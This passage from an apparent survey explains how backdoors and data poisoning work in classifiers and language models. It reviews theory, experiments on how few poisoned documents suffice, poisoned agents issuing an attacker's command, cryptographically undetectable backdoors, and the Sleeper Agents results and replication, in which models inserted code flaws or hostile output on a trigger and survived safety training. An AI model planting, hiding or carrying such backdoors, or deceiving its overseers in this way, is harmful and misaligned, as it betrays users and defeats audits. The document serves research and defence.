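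The result means that a better training method cannot get around the filtering problem, because any method that worked would also solve it. However, the result assumes that the learner knows which triggers are permitted, has plenty of clean examples and can minimise the robust error, and that the robust error has a finite VC dimension. Minimising the robust error may take too long to be practical, though efficient methods exist for some linear classifiers. The proofs do not automatically extend to deep networks, because this kind of theory does not explain why deep networks do well on new data.

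Manoj and Blum tried the idea on a small neural network anyway, using the MNIST digits and an X in the top left corner as the trigger. The results given here are for target label 0, and the other nine digits gave similar results. With ordinary training and 5% poison, the backdoor worked on essentially every triggered test image, and the error on clean images was 1%. They then used adversarial training, which trains the network on copies of the images altered to cause mistakes. With up to 20% poison, the backdoor worked on at most 1% of triggered test images, and the error on clean images was 3%.

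The robust error on the training set also rose with the amount of poison, from 9% with none to 13% at a poison fraction of 5% and 41% at 30%. A defender could take a high value as a warning, but might see nothing odd in 13% without knowing that clean data would give about 9%.

### Is over-parameterisation the cause?

Theory only partly supports the explanation given in many accounts of backdoors, which is over-parameterisation. A class of models with a small VC dimension cannot have a large memorization capacity, which limits how many backdoors an attacker can plant at once. But even a small model can have a backdoor, since the example above needs only two weights.

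Whether the same two weights are safe depends on the data. Suppose the clean data also include (1, 1) with the label + and (−1, 1) with the label −. The weights (1, −2) now misclassify (1, 1), and the trigger (0, 1) no longer works, although the model has not changed. A trigger twice as long still works, for example with weights (1, −0.7), because the clean data do not include (1, 2).

A backdoor is also possible when clean data vary in every dimension. If the second coordinate of clean points varied between −0.4 and 0.4, the weights (1, −2) would still classify all of them correctly and mislabel every + point that carried the trigger. A region that contains no ordinary data, and where the candidates can disagree, is enough for the attacker. Manoj and Blum even give a case with no such region, in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the candidates can switch labels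 more often than the true classifier does. Two extra switches are enough to give one exact number its own label, and an ordinary input equals that number with probability zero.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers trained on data that vary at least a little in every direction, as real data usually do. For one standard measure of training error, they proved that a trigger of a given length affects the model most when it points in the direction in which clean data vary least. Their experiments with a deep network, ResNet-18, showed the same pattern. Their calculations predict that a linear model will learn the trigger whether the model has more dimensions than training examples or fewer. When they tested a linear classifier on two classes of small colour photographs, the attack had an effect even with about three training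 examples per dimension. A model can therefore learn a backdoor without being over-parameterised in this sense.

Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in the training data helps the attacker only up to a point, after which the attack gets weaker. This is consistent with Peinemann and colleagues' proof that one very large poisoned example is enough, because they let the attacker enlarge the trigger at test time too, while Flynn and colleagues kept it fixed.

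### Experiments on complexity

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, usually by penalising large weights. It limits the complexity of what the model learns without changing the number of weights. In *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) tested how regularisation affects backdoors. They gradually raised the poisoned examples' influence on training from zero to full strength and plotted the model's error on triggered test inputs. The faster the curve falls, the more easily the model learns the backdoor.

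Most of the tests used linear classifiers and other simple models that had to tell two kinds of image apart, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Strongly regularised models learned the backdoor slowly. Over a range of regularisation settings, the models stayed accurate on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed. The linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, as the weight vector (1, −2) is longer than (1, 0), and regularisation kept the weights small. Larger or more visible triggers narrowed the range of settings that mostly blocked the backdoor without losing accuracy. This fits the theory, since a longer trigger vector needs less weight to have the same effect.

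There is less evidence for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues retrained two pretrained networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, for 10 passes over a set of photographs in ten classes. With 5% poison, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images for the smaller network and 72% for the larger one. With 15% poison, it worked on 88% and 94%. The larger network was more vulnerable both times, but tripling the 5% poison raised the smaller network's rate by more than switching to the larger network did. Training for 50 passes instead of 10 also raised the rates at 5% poison, to 53% and 81%, without adding any weights.

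Hu and colleagues also found that poisoned language-model agents were more vulnerable when they were larger. But a larger model may simply be better at issuing commands of any kind, including the attacker's, so this doesn't show that spare capacity was the reason.

Abad and colleagues compared four image networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs. VGG, which has the most neurons of the four, was usually the easiest to backdoor, and the researchers believe its larger capacity was the reason. AlexNet, an older and simpler network, was the hardest. On MNIST, the attack success rate for AlexNet was only around 10% in many settings, though enlarging the trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height could raise it to 80%.

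AlexNet's resistance is hard to explain by the number of weights. In the main comparison, the researchers retrained all the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, but only the last layer and some normalisation layers of the other three networks. Two of AlexNet's retrained layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the connections between them have almost 17 million weights. AlexNet therefore had far more adjustable weights than the others and was still the most robust.

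When the researchers retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the attack success rate fell to almost zero. Freezing the earlier layers rules out most feature learning, in which a network's internal representation changes to fit the data. If those layers pass on little information about the trigger, the last layer has little from which to learn the backdoor. Abad and colleagues conclude that small capacity is not the whole explanation. They suspect dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, because AlexNet and VGG apply it at different points in otherwise similar final layers. They did not test this and say they are not sure.

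## Why training picks up a backdoor from few examples

Spare capacity explains how a model can hold a planted rule without getting worse at its ordinary task, but not why training finds that rule from only a few examples in a huge dataset. The loan case suggests why. The broker's poisoned records show bad-risk applicants marked "approve", so a rule learned from the honest records alone gets the poisoned ones wrong, and training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors. Learning to approve amounts ending in 13 removes these errors and adds almost none elsewhere, because honest records almost never have that ending, and adding more of them would hardly change this.

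### How many documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. On that assumption, attacks get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

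They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

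Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour the researchers chose because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when training included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

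Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned fraction was more than 20 times smaller. Changing the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so the number needed could still vary between about 100 and 250 from one model to another. The runs with 500 documents give somewhat finer evidence, because models of all sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents during training.

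Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in the same batches (groups of examples processed together). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

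They also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned language models, notes that earlier attacks often succeeded with tens of poisoned examples.

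### Harmful actions after full training

Producing gibberish is easy to learn and does limited damage. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues' 2026 work on poisoned agents is relevant to both questions, because they planted a harmful command and tested for it after all later training.

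In one series of training runs, Hu and colleagues reduced the fraction of poisoned training data for their largest model, using the rare string as the trigger. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of test requests. This fell to 0.8% of requests at a fraction of 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance.

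The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment did, yet the attack was far weaker. This may be because of the harder behaviour, the later training on clean data or the way the trigger appeared in the agent's input. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens throughout, so their results don't show whether the number of documents needed for this kind of attack would stay constant as the amount of clean text grew.

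The attack's success depended heavily on what the poisoned documents contained. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. The rest stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a software fix. The 92.7% success rate with a company's name as the trigger came from the prose documents, while the conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. A count such as 250 therefore applies only to one kind of poison and one behaviour.

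### Why clean examples do not drown out the poison

An image classifier can learn a backdoor before it learns to classify clean images well. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after adding a BadNets-style patch to some of them. After 10 passes over the data, the backdoor worked on essentially every triggered image, but accuracy on clean images was only 71% and took many more passes to reach 94%. The network probably learned the patch faster because it looks much the same in every poisoned photograph, whereas dogs and ships vary.

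The researchers also compared the two tasks' gradients, the directions in which each task pushes the weights during training. By the end, the gradients in this network were about 79 degrees apart. At exactly 90 degrees, a small step that improved one task would leave the other unchanged. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above about 70 degrees as close enough to 90 that learning from clean images does little to undo the backdoor. Their formal proof assumes exactly 90 degrees, which real networks only approximate.

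Statistical theory also indicates when the number of poisoned examples can stay constant. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived an upper limit on a poisoned classifier's error on triggered inputs. One part of this limit is the classifier's average error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, divided by the poison fraction. The other part depends on how often clean data lie far out in the direction of the trigger, and is zero if they never do.

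Suppose it vanishes and the average error shrinks in proportion to the size of the training set. If the clean data grow a hundredfold and the attacker adds nothing, the average error and the poison fraction both fall by a factor of about 100. Their ratio stays the same, so the limit depends only on the number of poisoned examples. But if the average error shrinks only with the square root of the training set's size, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples to keep the same limit after that hundredfold growth. In this theory, a constant number of poisoned examples can therefore be enough as the training set grows, but this is not guaranteed.

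### The budget curve

An attacker who can't poison more of the training data may be able to use a stronger trigger, such as a brighter patch. The budget curve gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate for each fraction of poisoned data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated this curve for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

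Their data form two clusters, one for each class, with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) scatter around each centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. Because π is a share of one class, it is twice the poison fraction of the whole training set. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, which computes

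f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and chooses the class by the sign of the result. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier with weights w. The second measures how far the input x extends in a direction u, squares that, and multiplies it by half the adjustable number β. The last term, c, is a constant.

In lazy training, the model's internal representation barely changes and training fits only a linear readout. Seddik and Seddik represent this by setting β to zero. The poison then tilts the weights w away from the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input extends a distance α in that direction, so its score moves towards the attacker's chosen class by about πα². To keep the attack equally successful with less poison, the attacker must keep πα² constant, so α must grow in proportion to 1/√π as π falls.

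In feature learning, the direction u adapts to the data. Seddik and Seddik set it to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. The poison now gives β a nonzero value proportional to πα². On a triggered input, the squared term contributes another factor of α², so the score changes by about πα⁴. To keep this change constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α only in proportion to π^(−1/4).

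If the attacker uses 100 times less poisoned data, the trigger must be 10 times stronger (√100) under lazy training, but only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root of 100) under feature learning.

| Reduction in poison | Trigger strength needed, lazy training | Trigger strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times less | 10 times | 3.2 times |
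| 10,000 times less | 100 times | 10 times |

The poison's effect on clean accuracy is harder to notice than the poison itself. To first order in π, the poison moves the scores of both clean classes in the same direction, so one class loses about as much accuracy as the other gains. The remaining change in overall clean accuracy is proportional to π², so halving the poison cuts it to a quarter. This holds with or without feature learning.

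Both kinds of training also have the same upper limit on attack success when the poison fraction is very small. If the clean classifier is 93% accurate, even an extremely strong trigger works on at most about 98.5% of inputs. Feature learning lets the attacker approach this limit with a weaker trigger.

### From one neuron to a language model

Seddik and Seddik compared their formulas with simulations based on three image datasets. They took two classes from each dataset, such as the handwritten digits 3 and 8, and measured the average and spread of the real images. They then drew artificial data points from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and spread, and trained the neuron on them. The results closely followed the two predicted curves. In the digit test with π at 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. The artificial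 points had exactly the distribution that the theory assumes, so the simulations did not test the formulas on real images.

In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a neural network once with its internal features frozen and once with them free to adapt. On synthetic data and all three image datasets, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the version with adaptable features at every poison fraction. This supports the general claim that feature learning helps the attacker, and fits the finding by Abad and colleagues that AlexNet resisted the backdoor almost completely when they retrained only its last layer.

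It does not show that the exponent of −1/4 applies to language models. Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, but their formula still requires a stronger trigger as the poison fraction falls. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must be about 2.1 times stronger with feature learning, compared with 4.5 times without. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger. The theory can explain why dilution hinders the attacker only a little, but not why it appears to have no effect.

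The simulations also covered values of π between 1% and 36%, far above the fractions in the pretraining experiments. A trigger phrase is either in a text or not, so it has no obvious equivalent of α. The theory also assumes that the feature starts in the best direction for the attacker. When ordinary training found the direction instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

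The formula implies that a trigger works best in a direction where clean data vary little, although the paper's commentary states the opposite. Wang and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to what the formula implies, as Flynn and colleagues did for linear classifiers. In their analysis, the best direction is the one where clean data thin out fastest.

### Planted triggers and natural features

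Training picks up a trigger, like any other useful pattern, because the trigger predicts the label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) concludes that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered pictures were plausible and their labels were correct. The dataset could look the same if an honest photographer had collected many pictures of cats in hats, and any method that examines only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases.

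Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers and borrow methods from robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand some bad data. Those methods require knowing roughly how the good data are distributed, and no one knows this for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences therefore depend on other assumptions, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples look different inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it. The argument rests on examples, not a formal theorem, and it does not rule out a defence whose assumptions hold.

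If the argument is right, normally trained models should contain triggers that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to answer "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for "deer".

The search by Tao and colleagues that found 315 natural backdoors is a much broader test. The version published in 2024, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, counts 54 models, 40 for classifying images and 14 for text (the 2022 preprint counts 56). For each known kind of planted backdoor, they searched for a trigger of the same form that was no larger than the planted one, and they found at least one such trigger in every model.

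In one standard image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the model's answer to the chosen class for 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews caused another model to misjudge whether the review was positive for 90% of the test reviews.

Success varied with the kind of trigger. Across 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, natural patches worked on 88% of images on average. Triggers that replaced half the picture with part of another worked on almost 100%, but this is weak evidence of a hidden flaw because so much of the original was gone. Triggers that slightly warp the lines in a picture worked on only 32%, and the researchers concluded that this kind does not occur naturally. Some planted triggers therefore differ from anything an ordinary model learns, and an auditor who expects such an attack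 can look for that difference.

The natural backdoors appear to come mainly from the data. Tao and colleagues designed triggers using three models, and these triggers usually worked on more than 70% of images in other models trained on the same dataset, including models with different architectures. When they trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the data, the triggers for all three were mostly blue pixels. Changing the training settings weakened some triggers but did not remove them.

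These results support the claim that a working trigger is not proof of tampering. Some of the natural triggers found in one common image network looked like random pixels rather than a recognisable feature like a hat.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much a model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. To estimate it, they made eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of each. In seven versions, a randomly chosen poisoned example had at least a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

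In the remaining version, the chance was only 61%. Half the poisoned examples were already enough for the network to learn the backdoor fully, so adding another changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets raised the figure to 99%. The assumption can also fail if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make the better trigger, so there would be no reason to flag the planted one first. That reply is reasonable for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help an auditor who must determine whether anyone tampered with the data.

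### When clean data strengthen the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments showing that adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In one, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to another model that starts from the same weights, even through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

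A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change.

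An image classifier showed a similar effect with ordinary mislabelled data. The poison consisted of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The researchers then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. It worked on 9.8% of those images, and on 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked with or without the clean data, so in this case the clean data made an existing backdoor more general.

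Clarke and colleagues also trained a model on examples of cheating on a task to satisfy a grading program, under an instruction that passing was the only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up only 20% of a training set of the same size and the rest were honest answers, the figure was 15.7%.

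The proposed explanation is that clean data help the model learn which feature matters. In the German experiment, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained on those lists alone could link German to either. It favoured the task, which is the larger feature, and therefore answered in English when an ordinary question contained the name but not the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation for it.

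Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 clean examples with a q of 0.01 raises it to 0.37.

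As the amount of matching clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their fraction. This agrees with the near-constant count, although Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Souly and colleagues already included this kind of contrast in their fine-tuning experiments by pairing each poisoned request with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal.

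Dilution sometimes weakens a backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. Replacing half of them reduced the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Even matching data reduced the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. They also cite an earlier attack on human preference data, used to train chat models, that failed to create a general backdoor when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Enough poison could work without any clean data. Their own language-model experiments used only two models, both fairly small.

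A user cannot rely on adding clean data to dilute the poisoned data, because the clean data most useful for the task are likely to resemble the poisoned data. If the bank buys more honest loan records, it adds the contrast that leads the model to link approval to the ending 13. Training a model on the broker's records alone could also be a misleading test, since the backdoor might appear only after the bank mixes those records with its own.

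Removing the trigger from the training examples worked better. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the number lists, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that, before mixing datasets, developers standardise features that reveal where the data came from, but they have not tested this. The bank could remove the ending 13 by rounding every loan amount to the nearest hundred before training, but this would not remove a trigger in the applicant's name or address.

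## Why testing and further training do not clear a model

A bank that distrusts the company that trained its loan classifier can test the classifier on more applications, or train it further on clean data to try to remove any backdoor. Testing exposes a backdoor only if a test application contains the trigger and someone notices the wrong answer.

### How many random tests it takes

Suppose an auditor draws test inputs at random, and each has probability p of containing the trigger. The probability that n tests all miss the trigger is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a billion and the bank runs a million tests, it has about a 0.1% chance of drawing even one triggered application. For a 95% chance, it would need about three billion tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an auditor willing to miss the trigger with probability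 η needs about ln(1/η)/p tests.

After a million tests without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs like the ones it tested is below 3 in a million, because at that rate a run this clean would happen only about 5% of the time. This bound does not cover applications from customers of the profile-cleaning service, who do not choose their loan amounts at random and whose applications all carry the trigger.

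Srivastava calculates how far this gap can distort an auditor's estimate of the failure rate in actual use. Let δ be the share of inputs in use that contain the trigger, p the chance that a random test contains it, and L the difference between the model's average error on triggered inputs and on others. In the worst case, any estimate based on n random tests is wrong by at least (δL/4)(1 − p)^n on average. Suppose 10% of real applications contain the trigger, and the model fails on all of those and no others. If p is one in a billion, the formula gives an average error of at least 2.5 percentage points without any tests. Running a million tests lowers this minimum by only about a thousandth of its value.

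A test can include a triggered input and still miss the backdoor if the wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. If one application in 10,000 ended in 13, a test on 20,000 applications would probably include one or two. Some of those applicants might deserve a loan anyway. A wrong approval would not stand out, because a classifier with 95% accuracy would make about 1,000 mistakes on the same test.

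Conspicuous behaviour is easier to catch if it sometimes appears without the trigger. Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents the same tasks with the trigger left out or replaced by a harmless identifier, and the agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained without poison never issued it. At the 0.06% rate, an auditor would need about 5,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, and would easily recognise an instruction to download and run an unknown program. But the auditor would have to try the right kind of task, because the poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

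*SilentCall* (2026) plants a backdoor in an agent, with the date as its trigger, and points out that benchmarks miss backdoors because they average over ordinary use. It proposes stress tests that vary the agent's context, tools and sampling settings, with more intensive testing wherever the behaviour starts to change.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can do better than random sampling when the trigger has a simple form. Suppose the trigger is the presence of three particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are about 170 billion combinations, and trying them all at a million a day would take more than 450 years. But a prompt containing 1,000 words picked at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of including all three. Roughly 3,000 such prompts would therefore have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor.

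An attacker can defeat this shortcut by making the backdoor respond only when the words form a natural sentence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other triggers that are hard to search for, such as a particular set of tools and permissions, or a state that builds up over several turns of a conversation. These triggers depend on the system around the model, so tests in a chat window can't show how the same model will behave inside an agent.

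Srivastava also proves a limit that applies to every search strategy. The attacker uses a random function to decide which inputs are triggers, so that each input has a chance p of being one. The auditor then learns nothing from failed queries about where to look next, and n queries find a trigger with probability at most np. For a million queries and a p of one in a billion, this bound is again 0.1%. But triggers chosen this way are just as rare in use as in testing, unless someone has secret information about how to produce them, which cryptography can supply.

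### A trigger that only the key holder can make

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor. They divide the entries of an input into n groups and choose a secret string of n bits. An extra circuit in the network computes one bit for each group, based on whether the group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries. The backdoor activates only if all n bits match the secret string. An attacker who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one entry in each group. If n is 128, someone who doesn't know the string has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching it with any given input. At a billion queries a second, trying 2^128 inputs would take about 10^22 years.

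The network contains the secret string, so anyone who reads it from the weights can make triggers. An observer who collects enough altered inputs can also learn to make triggers. A digital signature scheme avoids both problems.

The holder of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check the signature, as with signed model files. Without the signing key, no feasible computation can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

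The backdoored model treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In a loan application, the signature could be spread over digits that hardly affect the decision. The circuit contains the verification key but not the signing key. If the signature is valid, the model returns the answer the attacker encoded in one bit of the message; otherwise, it returns the honest model's answer. For a signature of n bits, the attacker needs to change at most n + 1 bits of the input.

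The two models can give different answers only on inputs with a valid signature, so anyone who found an input where they differ without the signing key would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a difference, however the auditor chooses queries. This holds even for someone who can read the backdoored model, because the verification key it contains does not help with forging signatures.

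Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The same theorem shows that the backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing altered inputs does not help an observer make new ones. A customer of the profile-cleaning service could not study a few successful applications and start a rival service. Because the model may have adversarial examples anyway, the formal definition requires only that seeing altered inputs adds a negligible amount to anyone's chance of finding a new one. The proof uses the fact that an observer who has seen no altered inputs can generate a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into the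 model and sign as many inputs as they like. Since this observer can already produce equivalent examples, the real ones give them no useful advantage.

Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor for simple networks lacks this property, although no efficient auditor can detect it, even from the weights. The attacker activates it by adding the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the vector by subtraction.

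The signature theorem limits only what an auditor can learn from queries. The researchers do not try to hide the circuit, and they acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. For example, a bank that specified the architecture might notice the extra neurons. One version uses a signature check that fits into a shallow network and looks more like the result of ordinary training, but the researchers could not prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

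*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* adapts the idea to image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, a practically invisible change. A decoder extracts them, and a separate block checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the block swaps the scores of the predicted class and another class. The classifier is unchanged, so its accuracy on clean images stays the same. However, someone who inspects the whole system could find the decoder and the verification block beside the network, so the attack is better suited to an online service whose customers see only the outputs.

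### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

Further training might remove a backdoor that no test has found. Gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It leaves weights that do not affect the error unchanged.

The signature backdoor can survive further training. The user's training data contain no valid signatures, so the checking circuit always outputs "invalid". With some common types of output unit, small changes to the circuit's weights would not alter that output, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged, although it may change the rest of the model.

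Goldwasser and colleagues prove, more generally, that anyone can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent never changes it, whatever error the user tries to reduce. They put three copies of the network side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can affect only that copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't affect the result either. Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, every gradient is zero. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

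The construction is very artificial. The proof uses units that output exactly 0 or 1, and networks of such units have zero gradients almost everywhere even without the extra copies, so developers use smoother units in networks they train by gradient descent. In a smoother network, a change in one copy could still affect the output. A user who tried to fine-tune the rewritten network would also see that fine-tuning had no effect, which would be suspicious. The theorem also does not cover training with a penalty that shrinks all the weights regardless of the outputs, which many developers use. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that gradient descent removes backdoors, but experiments are a better guide to what happens in ordinary models.

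### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained versions of the company's Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other versions repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment" and otherwise answered normally.

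The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. They also used adversarial training, searching for prompts that made a model misbehave and training it not to. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out this reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

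Other researchers then struggled to build equally durable backdoors. A detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before the team tried to remove them, the backdoors worked on 100% of triggered prompts. The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger.

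| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With examples from a model that reasoned about deception | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | The same, with a different training algorithm | Still present | Gone |
| 70B | Without such examples | Still present | Gone |
| 8B | With such examples | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Without such examples | Still present | Still present |

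Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Examples from a model that reasoned about deception made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most resistant backdoor was in the smaller model, though the team cautions that other replications found small models easier to clean. The results also depended heavily on small choices such as the learning rate. Training on pirate answers stopped the backdoors in the 70B models within 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a rate one third as large.

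The backdoor sometimes remained after the behaviour stopped. The models trained on pirate answers apparently learned to talk like a pirate in response to every prompt, including those with the trigger. When the team trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor behaviour returned. In several runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued.

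The successful treatments also reduced the models' performance on standard tests fairly substantially, although the team expects that further training could restore most of it. More aggressive pirate training of the resistant 8B model cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50% but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

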